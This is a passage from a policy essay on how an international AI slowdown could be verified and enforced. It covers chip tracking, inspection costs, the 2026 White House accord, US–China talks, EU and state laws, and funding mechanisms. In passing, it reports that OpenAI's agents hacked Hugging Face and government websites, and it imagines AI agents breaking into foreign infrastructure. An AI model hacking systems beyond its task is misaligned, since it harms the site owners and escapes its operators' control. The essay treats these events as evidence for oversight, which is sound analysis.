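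The number of sites to check grows quickly as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Most of these probably have nothing to do with frontier AI, but inspectors might have to confirm that. A body that could visit 300 sites a year would reach between 23 and 90 per cent of the sites above 10 megawatts, but only 1 to 3 per cent of those above 0.1 megawatts. A falling limit could therefore cause enforcement congestion even if no developer became more inclined to cheat.

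By the time a verification system is ready, a dangerous capability could require too few chips to detect reliably. Suppose that it requires 100,000 chips today and that the requirement halves every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. After a little over three years it would require 10,000 chips, about the smallest number that inspectors could reliably detect. After five years, the time that Harack and colleagues assume the verification work will take, it would require about 3,100. The system would then work well in the data centres that inspectors knew about, but they would have lost their best method of finding the others.

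Chip tracking is less affected when violations require fewer chips, because a chip that inspectors have followed from the factory stays on the register. Some proposals already depend on tracking almost entirely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the agreement would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably detect. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. A higher limit is cheaper to enforce but permits more powerful models.

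Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether enforcement is technically possible. They leave aside legal and commercial obstacles, the response to a violation, and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A treaty could therefore fail well before enforcement became technically impossible.

### When transparency threatens security

The exposure of secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman is hard to avoid, because each side needs enough access to detect cheating by the other. The same access may show a rival where to attack, what to copy or how far behind the other side is. If detecting cheating requires more access than a government can safely allow, there will be no agreement, even if both governments would prefer mutual restraint.

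Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to a government and must give its rival a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If each ten percentage points of detection reduces the government's security by 0.5, the total loss is 2.5, and the agreement is worthwhile. If the data centres also do military work, the loss might be 0.7 for each ten points, or 3.5 in total, and the government would refuse.

Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and see it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Fingerprints and jointly trusted computers are meant to ease the trade-off by letting inspectors learn whether an operator complied and little else. Harack notes that designers can write code that keeps only what the check requires, but nobody can guarantee the same of a human inspector.

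*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments do not need to wait for new verification technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to buildings, messages, code and records of what the chips are doing. Many companies already keep detailed logs, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read them. Inspectors could also question employees and use AI systems to search the records for signs of a violation. This access would let them check rules that are hard to verify from outside, such as a ban on AI systems doing research by themselves.

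The obvious objection is that each country would be giving its companies' secrets to its rival. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal these secrets easily, through spies, cyberattacks or employees who change jobs. They also point out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

Neither reply fully answers the objection. Stealing secrets takes time and may fail, while an inspector with permission to read a company's code could learn the most valuable parts immediately. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but reading the code for a training method may be enough to copy it. The plan also can't reveal projects at undeclared sites, so it still relies on chip records and satellite images. Still, Choussat and Khoja have a good case that missing technology is not an absolute barrier. Scher and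 Thiergart similarly find that physical access can often substitute for tools that do not yet exist. Governments that feared a disaster more than losing secrets could begin with human inspectors.

### The costs that come first

Some verification costs, such as inspectors' pay, measuring devices and the computing power needed to re-run samples, rise with the number of sites. These costs would also rise if the limit on computing power fell. Other costs are largely fixed, and somebody has to pay them before the first check that depends on that spending. The judgements about unfinished work in this table are inferences from the designs, not published estimates.

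| Fixed cost | What an unfinished version is worth |
|---|---|
| Developing and attack-testing measuring devices | Little, because rivals would not trust them |
| Building a jointly trusted data centre | Almost nothing |
| Setting up a chip registry | A good deal, because partial coverage narrows the search |
| Training evaluators and inspectors | A good deal, because a few can begin work |

The first two items set a minimum that must be spent before an enforcement body can form, since half the money would not produce half the verification. That minimum depends on how much access governments will allow. If they accepted inspectors inside their companies, the body could open with trained staff and an incomplete registry. If they insisted on protecting every secret, it would need the devices and the data centre first. Using technology therefore makes an agreement politically easier to accept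 but raises the amount that somebody has to spend before it starts.

Published figures cover only small parts of what must be built. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap materials. A charity or a single company could afford that. A version that two hostile governments would trust would probably cost much more. Operating costs can also be substantial. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that one METR investigation, into the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, paid for the tokens.

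Each government also needs people who can understand the evidence, and its rival can't easily supply them. In China, many ministries and agencies have a stake in AI policy, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier systems, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The same article suggests that the United States and China will need at least one to two years to develop a set of technical and political arrangements, which probably won't amount to a single arms-control treaty.

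In late 2026, research groups and small companies are doing much of the published technical work. Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne and at MATS, a research fellowship programme where Cankaya is also a researcher. Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines network monitoring with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools. The firms say this team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which would make its results more useful than a vendor's demonstration.

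Fortune (2026) reports that the large AI developers are seeking neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Governments already contribute through the UK's AI Security Institute and the team at Lucid's test site. But none of these projects is a worldwide chip registry or a data centre that rival governments run together, which are probably two of the most expensive things an enforcement body would need.

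## Whether present AI oversight can grow into enforcement

Most of the oversight that frontier developers face in late 2026 depends on their consent. The main exceptions outside China are laws in the European Union and a few American states, which regulate how companies manage and disclose risks but don't limit how fast they develop AI. None of these arrangements is an enforcement body for a slowdown, but some might become part of one if their funding and powers grew.

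| Arrangement | Who pays | What it can inspect | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | Whatever a company shows its auditor | Nothing |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments | Nothing | Nothing |
| European Commission | EU budget | Documents, models and source code | Large fines, withdrawal of a model |
| State laws in California and New York | Mostly public budgets | Mainly company reports | Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million |
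| National AI institutes | Their governments | Models that companies share | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably the companies, at least for computing | Much of what an employee can see | Bad publicity |

It is harder to say whether these arrangements grow stronger with use, because most have existed in their present form for less than a year.

### An accord that companies apply to themselves

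On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page document asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings.

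Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government auditor and no single method of testing. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings could therefore look for a more lenient auditor. The findings go to the company's own board, and unless the company publishes them, a serious failure might do nothing to build outside support for stronger oversight.

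On 3 December, officials and the signatories set some deadlines, CNA reports. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a process for its internal controls. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against, and the first board reviews may cover standards that are only days old. A company could meet every deadline without anyone learning much about whether its safeguards work. The deadlines are still useful, because if a company announces nothing by the end of December, outsiders will be able to see that it missed one.

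A company that broke the accord would face no legal penalty, although Trump called the document "morally binding". It might displease the administration, which could matter to a firm such as Nvidia that needs export licences. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Their not signing puts the signatories at little disadvantage, since the accord does not require them to hold back any development that a rival might continue.

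The document allows for its measures to become laws or regulations, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The government's own role is less settled. A White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force began by commissioning a study of risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models. Trump has also said that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not say how it would operate.

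### A channel between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the terms much as the White House does, except for the name of the technology. But the White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

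US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging advice about tests does not oblige either country to run them or share the results. The alert channel had also not yet been set up, more than six weeks after the leaders agreed on it, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

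Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the meeting promises an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and quotes Xi as saying AI should always be under human control. Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

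The next day, Bessent described the most specific commitment, saying the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. It would also be very hard to verify, because the same computers can run software that recommends an attack and software that orders one. None of the terms officials described would limit training, admit inspectors or punish a violation.

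The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents from one country getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure. Without a channel, he says, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A channel is much less useful against cheating, since a government that secretly breaks an agreement is unlikely to report itself.

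Communication channels have taken on a role in verification before. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, and in 1987 they agreed to create nuclear risk reduction centres, which later carried the notifications that their missile treaties required. But that agreement came 24 years after the hotline, and the centres gained their role in verification because the two governments had separately negotiated treaties with inspections.

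The current American government does not want its AI dialogue with China to develop into enforcement. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The talks are tied to a difficult trade relationship. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through their existing trade consultations. Their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of safety talks, partly because Chinese officials no longer know whom in Washington they can talk to.

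### Laws with fines

Outside China, the European Commission probably has the strongest powers over frontier developers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

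For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If the Commission had a one-in-three chance of detecting a violation, the expected fine would be at most $500 million. A fine that large should make it unprofitable to skip safety tests to save a few million. It might not deter a company that expected to earn several billion from a lead of a few months, but the threat of losing access to the European market might.

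The Commission could not use these powers to enforce a slowdown, because the Act sets no limit on how capable a model may become. The Act also excludes AI that is only for military or national security purposes, and most research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could therefore fall largely outside the Act, even though AI that does AI research is among the things a slowdown would most need to cover.

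California, Illinois and New York have passed their own laws on frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

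These fines are too small to change a large developer's plans by themselves. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The duty to report may matter more, because it gives officials information that a company would otherwise keep to itself. A pattern of incidents would help them argue for stronger powers. But the duty could also discourage companies from looking hard for incidents.

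### Testers who depend on permission

Governments have also set up institutes that test models but cannot order a company to do anything. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received about $10 million a year in the mid-2020s. Both rely on developers to give them access to their models.

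The two institutes show that an oversight body can survive without legal powers. Both have outlasted the governments that founded them, although both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Their staff have gained experience that an inspectorate would need. But however experienced its staff, an institute that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid antagonising it.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company would see more than an institute that receives a finished model. Anthropic pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI promised to match the pledge. These evaluators could notice a model that the company never intends to release, or a safety test that managers have cancelled. They could tell the public but could not stop the work, and the company could later end the arrangement.

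A company can easily change a voluntary commitment. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker version that dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. No other party had to consent, and Anthropic faced no penalty.

The change can also be seen more favourably. If Anthropic is right that a company that pauses alone achieves little, its June offer to slow down alongside its rivals could do more good than the old pledge, provided someone can verify the slowdown. Its six-week delay in November also suggests that a company may show some restraint without a binding promise.

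### What inspection would need

The International Atomic Energy Agency's spending gives a rough idea of what routine inspections cost. In the early 2020s, the agency spent about €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, which covered more than 1,300 nuclear sites and involved around 3,000 inspection visits a year. That is about €115,000 per site each year. If AI inspections cost the same per site, the annual bill would depend mainly on the minimum size of data centre that inspectors had to cover. The site numbers below are estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

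| Sites to cover | Number of sites | Annual cost at the nuclear rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | €40 million to €150 million |
| Above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | €1.2 billion to €3.5 billion |

The British institute's budget is somewhat less than €80 million, which is within the range for the larger sites. The American centre's budget is less than a tenth of the top of that range. Both institutes already spend their money on testing and research, so neither could simply switch to inspections. The tokens for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost $400,000, so 25 such investigations would use up the American centre's whole budget before it paid any staff.

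These figures probably understate the cost of AI inspections. The nuclear agency has had decades to develop its methods, while an AI inspectorate would first have to pay for trusted measuring devices and perhaps a jointly run data centre. An inspector may also need longer to find out what thousands of chips are computing than to check a store of nuclear material. Still, regular visits to the world's largest data centres look affordable for a few rich governments. No existing arrangement gives anyone the right to make those visits in both the United States and China, and a larger budget for the institutes would not create one.

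### First steps or substitutes

Supporters of the present arrangements can argue that an inspectorate needs trained people and agreed methods before it can use strong powers. The accord will make six companies work with outside auditors, who will learn what evidence to ask for. If a law later required audits, it could adopt standards that companies had already tried. The GATT and the nuclear agency also began with weak powers, so a lack of penalties at the start does not rule out stronger enforcement later.

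Critics can reply that weak rules make stronger ones seem less necessary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the accord confirms the United States will stick to self-regulation for major developers. Every milestone a company meets will give it something to cite when legislators propose a law. The paperwork could look good while the risk remained, as in Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance.

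Interest in stronger rules has so far not fallen since September, as it should have if the accord had satisfied the demand for action. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll for the midterm elections of 3 November said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen members of the House of Representatives from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add audits for AI systems that help to build new models, and to expand incident reporting. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than it.

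This is better evidence of demand than of enforcement, because none of these proposals has become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Trump could veto their bills. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority. Existing bodies can therefore obstruct a new one even when their members agree the problem needs attention.

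It's also unclear whether the accord displaced stronger rules. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, so without the accord the federal government might have adopted no rules at all. A weak arrangement makes a strong one less likely only if the strong one had some chance of being adopted. That chance may be greater under the new Congress, which first meets in January 2027, than it was when the companies signed.

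New powers granted after the hacking incidents of summer 2026 would be stronger evidence that oversight can grow into enforcement. The European fines and the New York law do not count, because legislators had settled both before that summer. Most of the institutes' budget figures also predate the incidents, so they can't show how governments responded.

The clearest recent expansion of enforcement has been in chip exports. The US Commerce Department spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite, its agents stopped after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. After press reports in October and November caused a scandal, the department put Megaspeed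 on its export blacklist. It also tightened the rules on Chinese firms that rent restricted chips in other countries, and Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

This episode shows that an enforcer with legal powers and staff can become stricter within weeks when political pressure rises. Location checks would also help with the chip registry that an international agreement would need. But the United States is using these powers against China, which has threatened countermeasures. China may be less willing to join a shared registry if it expects the United States to use the data to find and block its chips.

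The accord is little more than two months old, far too new for anyone to tell lock-in from delay. Lock-in also seems doubtful domestically, because Congress, the European Union or a large state could each strengthen its own oversight without waiting for the others. The US–China channel is different, because neither government can create joint inspections alone. But as long as the American government rejects global governance of AI, the channel's weakness looks more like a lack of demand than a failure to coordinate.

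## How early investment could change the outcome, and the case against it

Early investment can help where several governments want an enforcement body but each is waiting for the others, though it cannot make a government want one. The right kind of help depends on what is holding the governments back.

| Early move | Obstacle it removes | When the help can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Seed funding | The first members would owe too much | When leaving costs members more than staying |
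| Temporary surge of inspections | There are too many violators to catch | When most violators have stopped |
| Verification research | Monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth | When rivals trust a working tool, though tools age |
| Founding coalition | Each party doubts that others will join | When outsiders lose by staying out |
| Conditional pledge | Whoever commits first may end up paying alone | When enough parties have signed |

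Seed funding has to continue after the enforcement body opens. In the earlier example of ten equal parties, support grew by itself once five were paying. A donor could cover the body's costs until then and stop. If the donor stopped when only four had joined, those four would be better off quitting, and the whole gift might be wasted.

Research spending can be wasted in the same way, because on Gan's figures it doesn't make any agreement possible until monitoring is cheap enough for both governments to accept. A surge of inspections also has to be large enough to work, but in the congestion example two extra inspections for a short time were enough.

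A founding coalition is most effective if it controls something that outsiders need. Governments that controlled the supply of advanced chips, for instance, could sell them only to members. Without such leverage, a larger coalition may give outsiders more to free ride on.

### A pledge that binds only when enough others sign

Suppose each of ten governments can deposit one unit of money with a neutral bank. If at least eight deposit by an agreed date, the bank passes the money to a new inspectorate. Otherwise it returns every deposit. As in the earlier inspectorate example, each unit spent produces 0.3 units of benefit for every government. The table shows what one government gains or loses, depending on how many of the other nine deposit.

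| Others that sign | It signs | It stays out | It stays out and faces a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The bank returns a government's money if too few others sign the pledge, so no government can end up paying alone. If seven others sign, a government gains 1.4 by signing too, because its signature creates the inspectorate. The pledge is then binding because the bank has already handed over the money.

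The condition does not stop governments from free riding once the threshold is met. A government that expects eight others to sign does better by staying out, so eight would probably pay and two would not. A penalty of 1 on outsiders, such as a tax on the chips they buy, would make signing at least as good as staying out in every row of the table.

All ten governments might still refuse, because one signature changes nothing if nobody else signs. But a government now risks very little by signing. If it lost 0.1 politically by signing and outsiders faced the penalty, a 7 per cent chance of being the decisive eighth signatory would be enough to justify signing.

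Conditional pledges work better for money than for restraint. A bank can hold a deposit, but a developer that pledged to slow down could wait for its rivals to stop and keep training. It is also easy to check whether parties have deposited money, and hard to check whether they have slowed their research. Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably do so is a conditional pledge of restraint, the harder kind. Parties could therefore use conditional pledges to fund inspectors first, and pledge restraint once the inspectors can check it.

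### Proposals to pay for preparation

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 request for tools to slow AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes wording that presents the effort as an extension of existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. The request does not specify a sum or an organisation to spend it, so it is more useful as evidence of demand for these tools than as a plan for providing them.

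*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, posted in August by the head of Amodo under the name tomsmilton, estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification for international agreements and that only about 15 engineers work on it full time. It recommends a verification team inside Britain's AI Security Institute and argues that even a £10 million project, about 15 per cent of the institute's annual budget, would put the country in the lead.

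The team would fund outside groups and run joint experiments with companies and other governments. It would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, whose experts know how a hostile state might attack the tools. Britain did something similar in 1988 and 1990, when it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. The institute could start even more cheaply by reviewing existing pilots and trying to disguise AI training as ordinary use of a finished model.

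Amodo would probably benefit from such a programme, as tomsmilton acknowledges, and it produced the spending estimates itself. Still, if the field is even roughly as small as they suggest, the lack of working tools is only weak evidence that they are impossible. The proposed £10 million would pay for research and experiments, but probably not for a data centre that rival governments both trust.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A pause would therefore depend on the risks found, not on the number of signatories. This might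 attract governments that oppose a pause now but would accept one after alarming test results. The proposal does not solve the funding problem, because the auditors need money and staff before they can find anything.

### Knowledge as a reward for restraint

A reward can also bring a country into an agreement when it would otherwise race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a bargain in which a lagging country gives up the most dangerous research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build these weapons and only nine have, though military alliances also help explain this.

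Sharing knowledge can sustain a bargain where cash payments would often fail. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the lagging country to catch up. The lagging country would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the lagging country could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the lagging country close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can last even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

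When the rewards for winning are high, a deal requires that the gap between the countries be neither too large nor too small. If near-term advances are also valuable, for example, a country that is too far behind cannot compel the leader to make a deal. An offer may therefore be possible only for a limited time. Sharing is also risky because it could help a cheater catch up sooner, shortening the response window that Gan's model depends on. Critics of the nuclear bargain similarly worry that civilian nuclear aid has spread weapons technology.

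### An intermediary that charges for cooperation

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a body that needs no dues. It would arrange deals in which rival labs share computing power, data or research results, and charge a fee for each deal. Because such deals bring dangerous AI closer, the fee would be a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. The body would spend the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It would exclude any lab that bypassed it to deal with a partner directly.

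The proposal builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which labs sometimes race even though the risks outweigh the benefits. Kapelko argues that enough safety research would prevent this, and that the body could begin with a single deal.

The paper also refers to a minimum starting subsidy that would protect the body from being bypassed, but it does not derive one. Its condition for preventing bypass compares the fee a lab would save with the value of the future deals it would lose, and does not include the size of the fund. A subsidy might help indirectly by attracting more deals, but Kapelko gives no formula for how many deals a given sum would attract.

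The paper gives a formula for the minimum flow of deals, but the formula assumes, for simplicity, that today's rate of safety progress has applied from the start. Without that assumption, increasing the flow of deals eventually makes matters worse if any of the money ends up making AI more capable.

The correct fee may also be more than labs would pay. Suppose that safety research proceeds at a rate of 0.1 a year in the model, labs do five years of it before deployment, and the value of their technology grows by 30 per cent a year. By Kapelko's formulas, the fee is then lower than the labs' gain from a deal only if a catastrophe would cost less than about five times the value of one lab's technology. A disaster that killed millions of people would cost far more. A lower fee would attract labs but would no longer cover the danger their deals create.

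The paper's more useful point is that what the starting fund buys matters more than its size. A body with little money could still do some good if it chose its projects well, but a well-funded one whose research mainly made AI more capable would be worse than having none. Verification research probably carries less of this risk, since a better power sensor, for example, does not make a model more capable.

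### When nobody knows how much is enough

Governments that want an enforcement body do not know how much they must invest before it works. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this uncertainty alone can destroy cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and made pledges they were free to break.

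When players knew their group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups succeeded. Making the loss a random amount between €10 and €20, instead of exactly €15, made no significant difference. When the number needed was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, 16 of 20 groups were certain to fail, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of failing.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). They kept two sets of groups from the first study and added three more, for a total of 500 students.

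| Chips needed | Average bought by the group | Groups certain to succeed | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None | 18% |

Their theory predicts the sharp change between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so a selfish player stops buying. The players are in a coordination game when the range is narrower than 15.8 chips and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

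The same reasoning applies to an enforcement body that works only once it has enough money. Suppose a working body is worth £40 million to each of ten governments, and the sum needed is equally likely to be anywhere from £50 million to £150 million. Within that range, an extra £1 million raises the chance of success by one percentage point. This is worth £4 million to the group but only £0.4 million to the government that pays, so each government prefers not to pay. If the range were £85 million to £115 million, the extra £1 million would be worth £1.33 million to the payer. In this example, a government gains from paying only if the range is narrower than £40 million, the value of a working body to that government.

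A refundable pledge could turn the unknown amount into a known target. The ten governments could agree to deposit £15 million each, which covers the worst case, and take everything back if anyone failed to pay. Each would gain £25 million if all paid and nothing if it refused. But if one government refused, the other nine might go ahead without it, using their £135 million, which has an 85 per cent chance of being enough. A government that expected this would refuse, because staying out would be worth £34 million rather than £25 million. The experiments did not test such binding pledges.

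Research can also narrow the range if it is precise enough and arrives in time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six over ten rounds. At first, groups knew only that they needed a sum between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some learned that the sum was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

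The narrower range raised average contributions from $101 to $124, while the wider one raised them only to $109, which was not a significant increase. Seven of the ten groups that learned the narrower range contributed at least $120, compared with three of the ten that learned nothing, though chance might explain this difference. Only two of the groups that learned the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have made them safe.

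Estimates for AI verification are much less precise. Tomsmilton puts even the amount already spent at between £5 million and £15 million. Smaller projects with known costs, such as a pilot in one data centre, should therefore be easier to fund than an entire inspectorate. They also have some value if nobody pays for the next stage, whereas in Magdeburg the chips did nothing to prevent the loss if the total fell short of the threshold.

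Barrett and Dannenberg think that climate negotiators should rely less on fear of crossing a threshold and more on treaty design. A treaty can make joining worthwhile by restricting trade with non-members or by setting technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them. Both ideas could apply to AI. For example, a common method of tracking chips would be more useful to each user as its coverage grew.

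### Objections to building early

A body founded too soon may enforce the wrong rules. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Safety tests are also immature. Small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's results, and Britain's AI institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

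Supporters can reply that a treaty's limits need not be permanent. One proposal would have members review the threshold at least once a year, and two researchers have suggested reviews every couple of months. Reviews answer the objection only if members can change the limit without unanimous consent. Otherwise an early mistake could last as long as the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspectors. Funding tools is less risky than setting legal limits early, because trained inspectors and a chip registry would be useful under many different rules.

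Spending may also be wasted if governments never want an agreement. The nuclear test-ban network shows that good monitoring does not make reluctant states ratify a treaty. But a small programme does not need a high chance of success. If an agreement were worth £1 billion to a country, spending £10 million would break even if it raised the chance of an agreement by one percentage point. However, nobody knows whether it would raise the chance even that much. The argument is much weaker for a full inspectorate, which would cost far more and have fewer uses without an agreement.

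Established companies might capture the body, turning it to their own advantage. They have most of the expertise, and a company that helps write the rules can favour requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. In Kapelko's plan, participants would help decide the fee, the spending and who may join. Kapelko relies on public records to keep the body honest, but concedes that a lab might stay even after the body broke its own rules, because the lab would still profit from its deals.

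Early public funding could make capture less likely by training inspectors whom the companies do not employ. That may be a better reason to act early than the hope of reaching a growth threshold. Public funding would not fully prevent capture, however, because officials may still hope for jobs in the industry and a government may want to protect its national champion.

The most serious worry is that whoever controlled a body able to stop dangerous AI could abuse its power, for example by halting a rival's work while letting an ally continue. Some proposals would also allow the most powerful models only in a single international laboratory, which would concentrate the technology as well as the power to police it.

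An inspectorate with narrower powers could report violations and leave penalties to its members, or use devices that show whether a company complied without revealing what it was doing. Scholefield and colleagues would also spread authority across a network of institutes. These limits reduce the danger of abuse but may weaken deterrence, particularly if several institutes have to agree before anyone can order a pause. How much power to give an inspectorate depends on whether an uncontrolled race is more dangerous than a powerful regulator, and people who agree about the technology can still disagree about that.

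### When waiting is better

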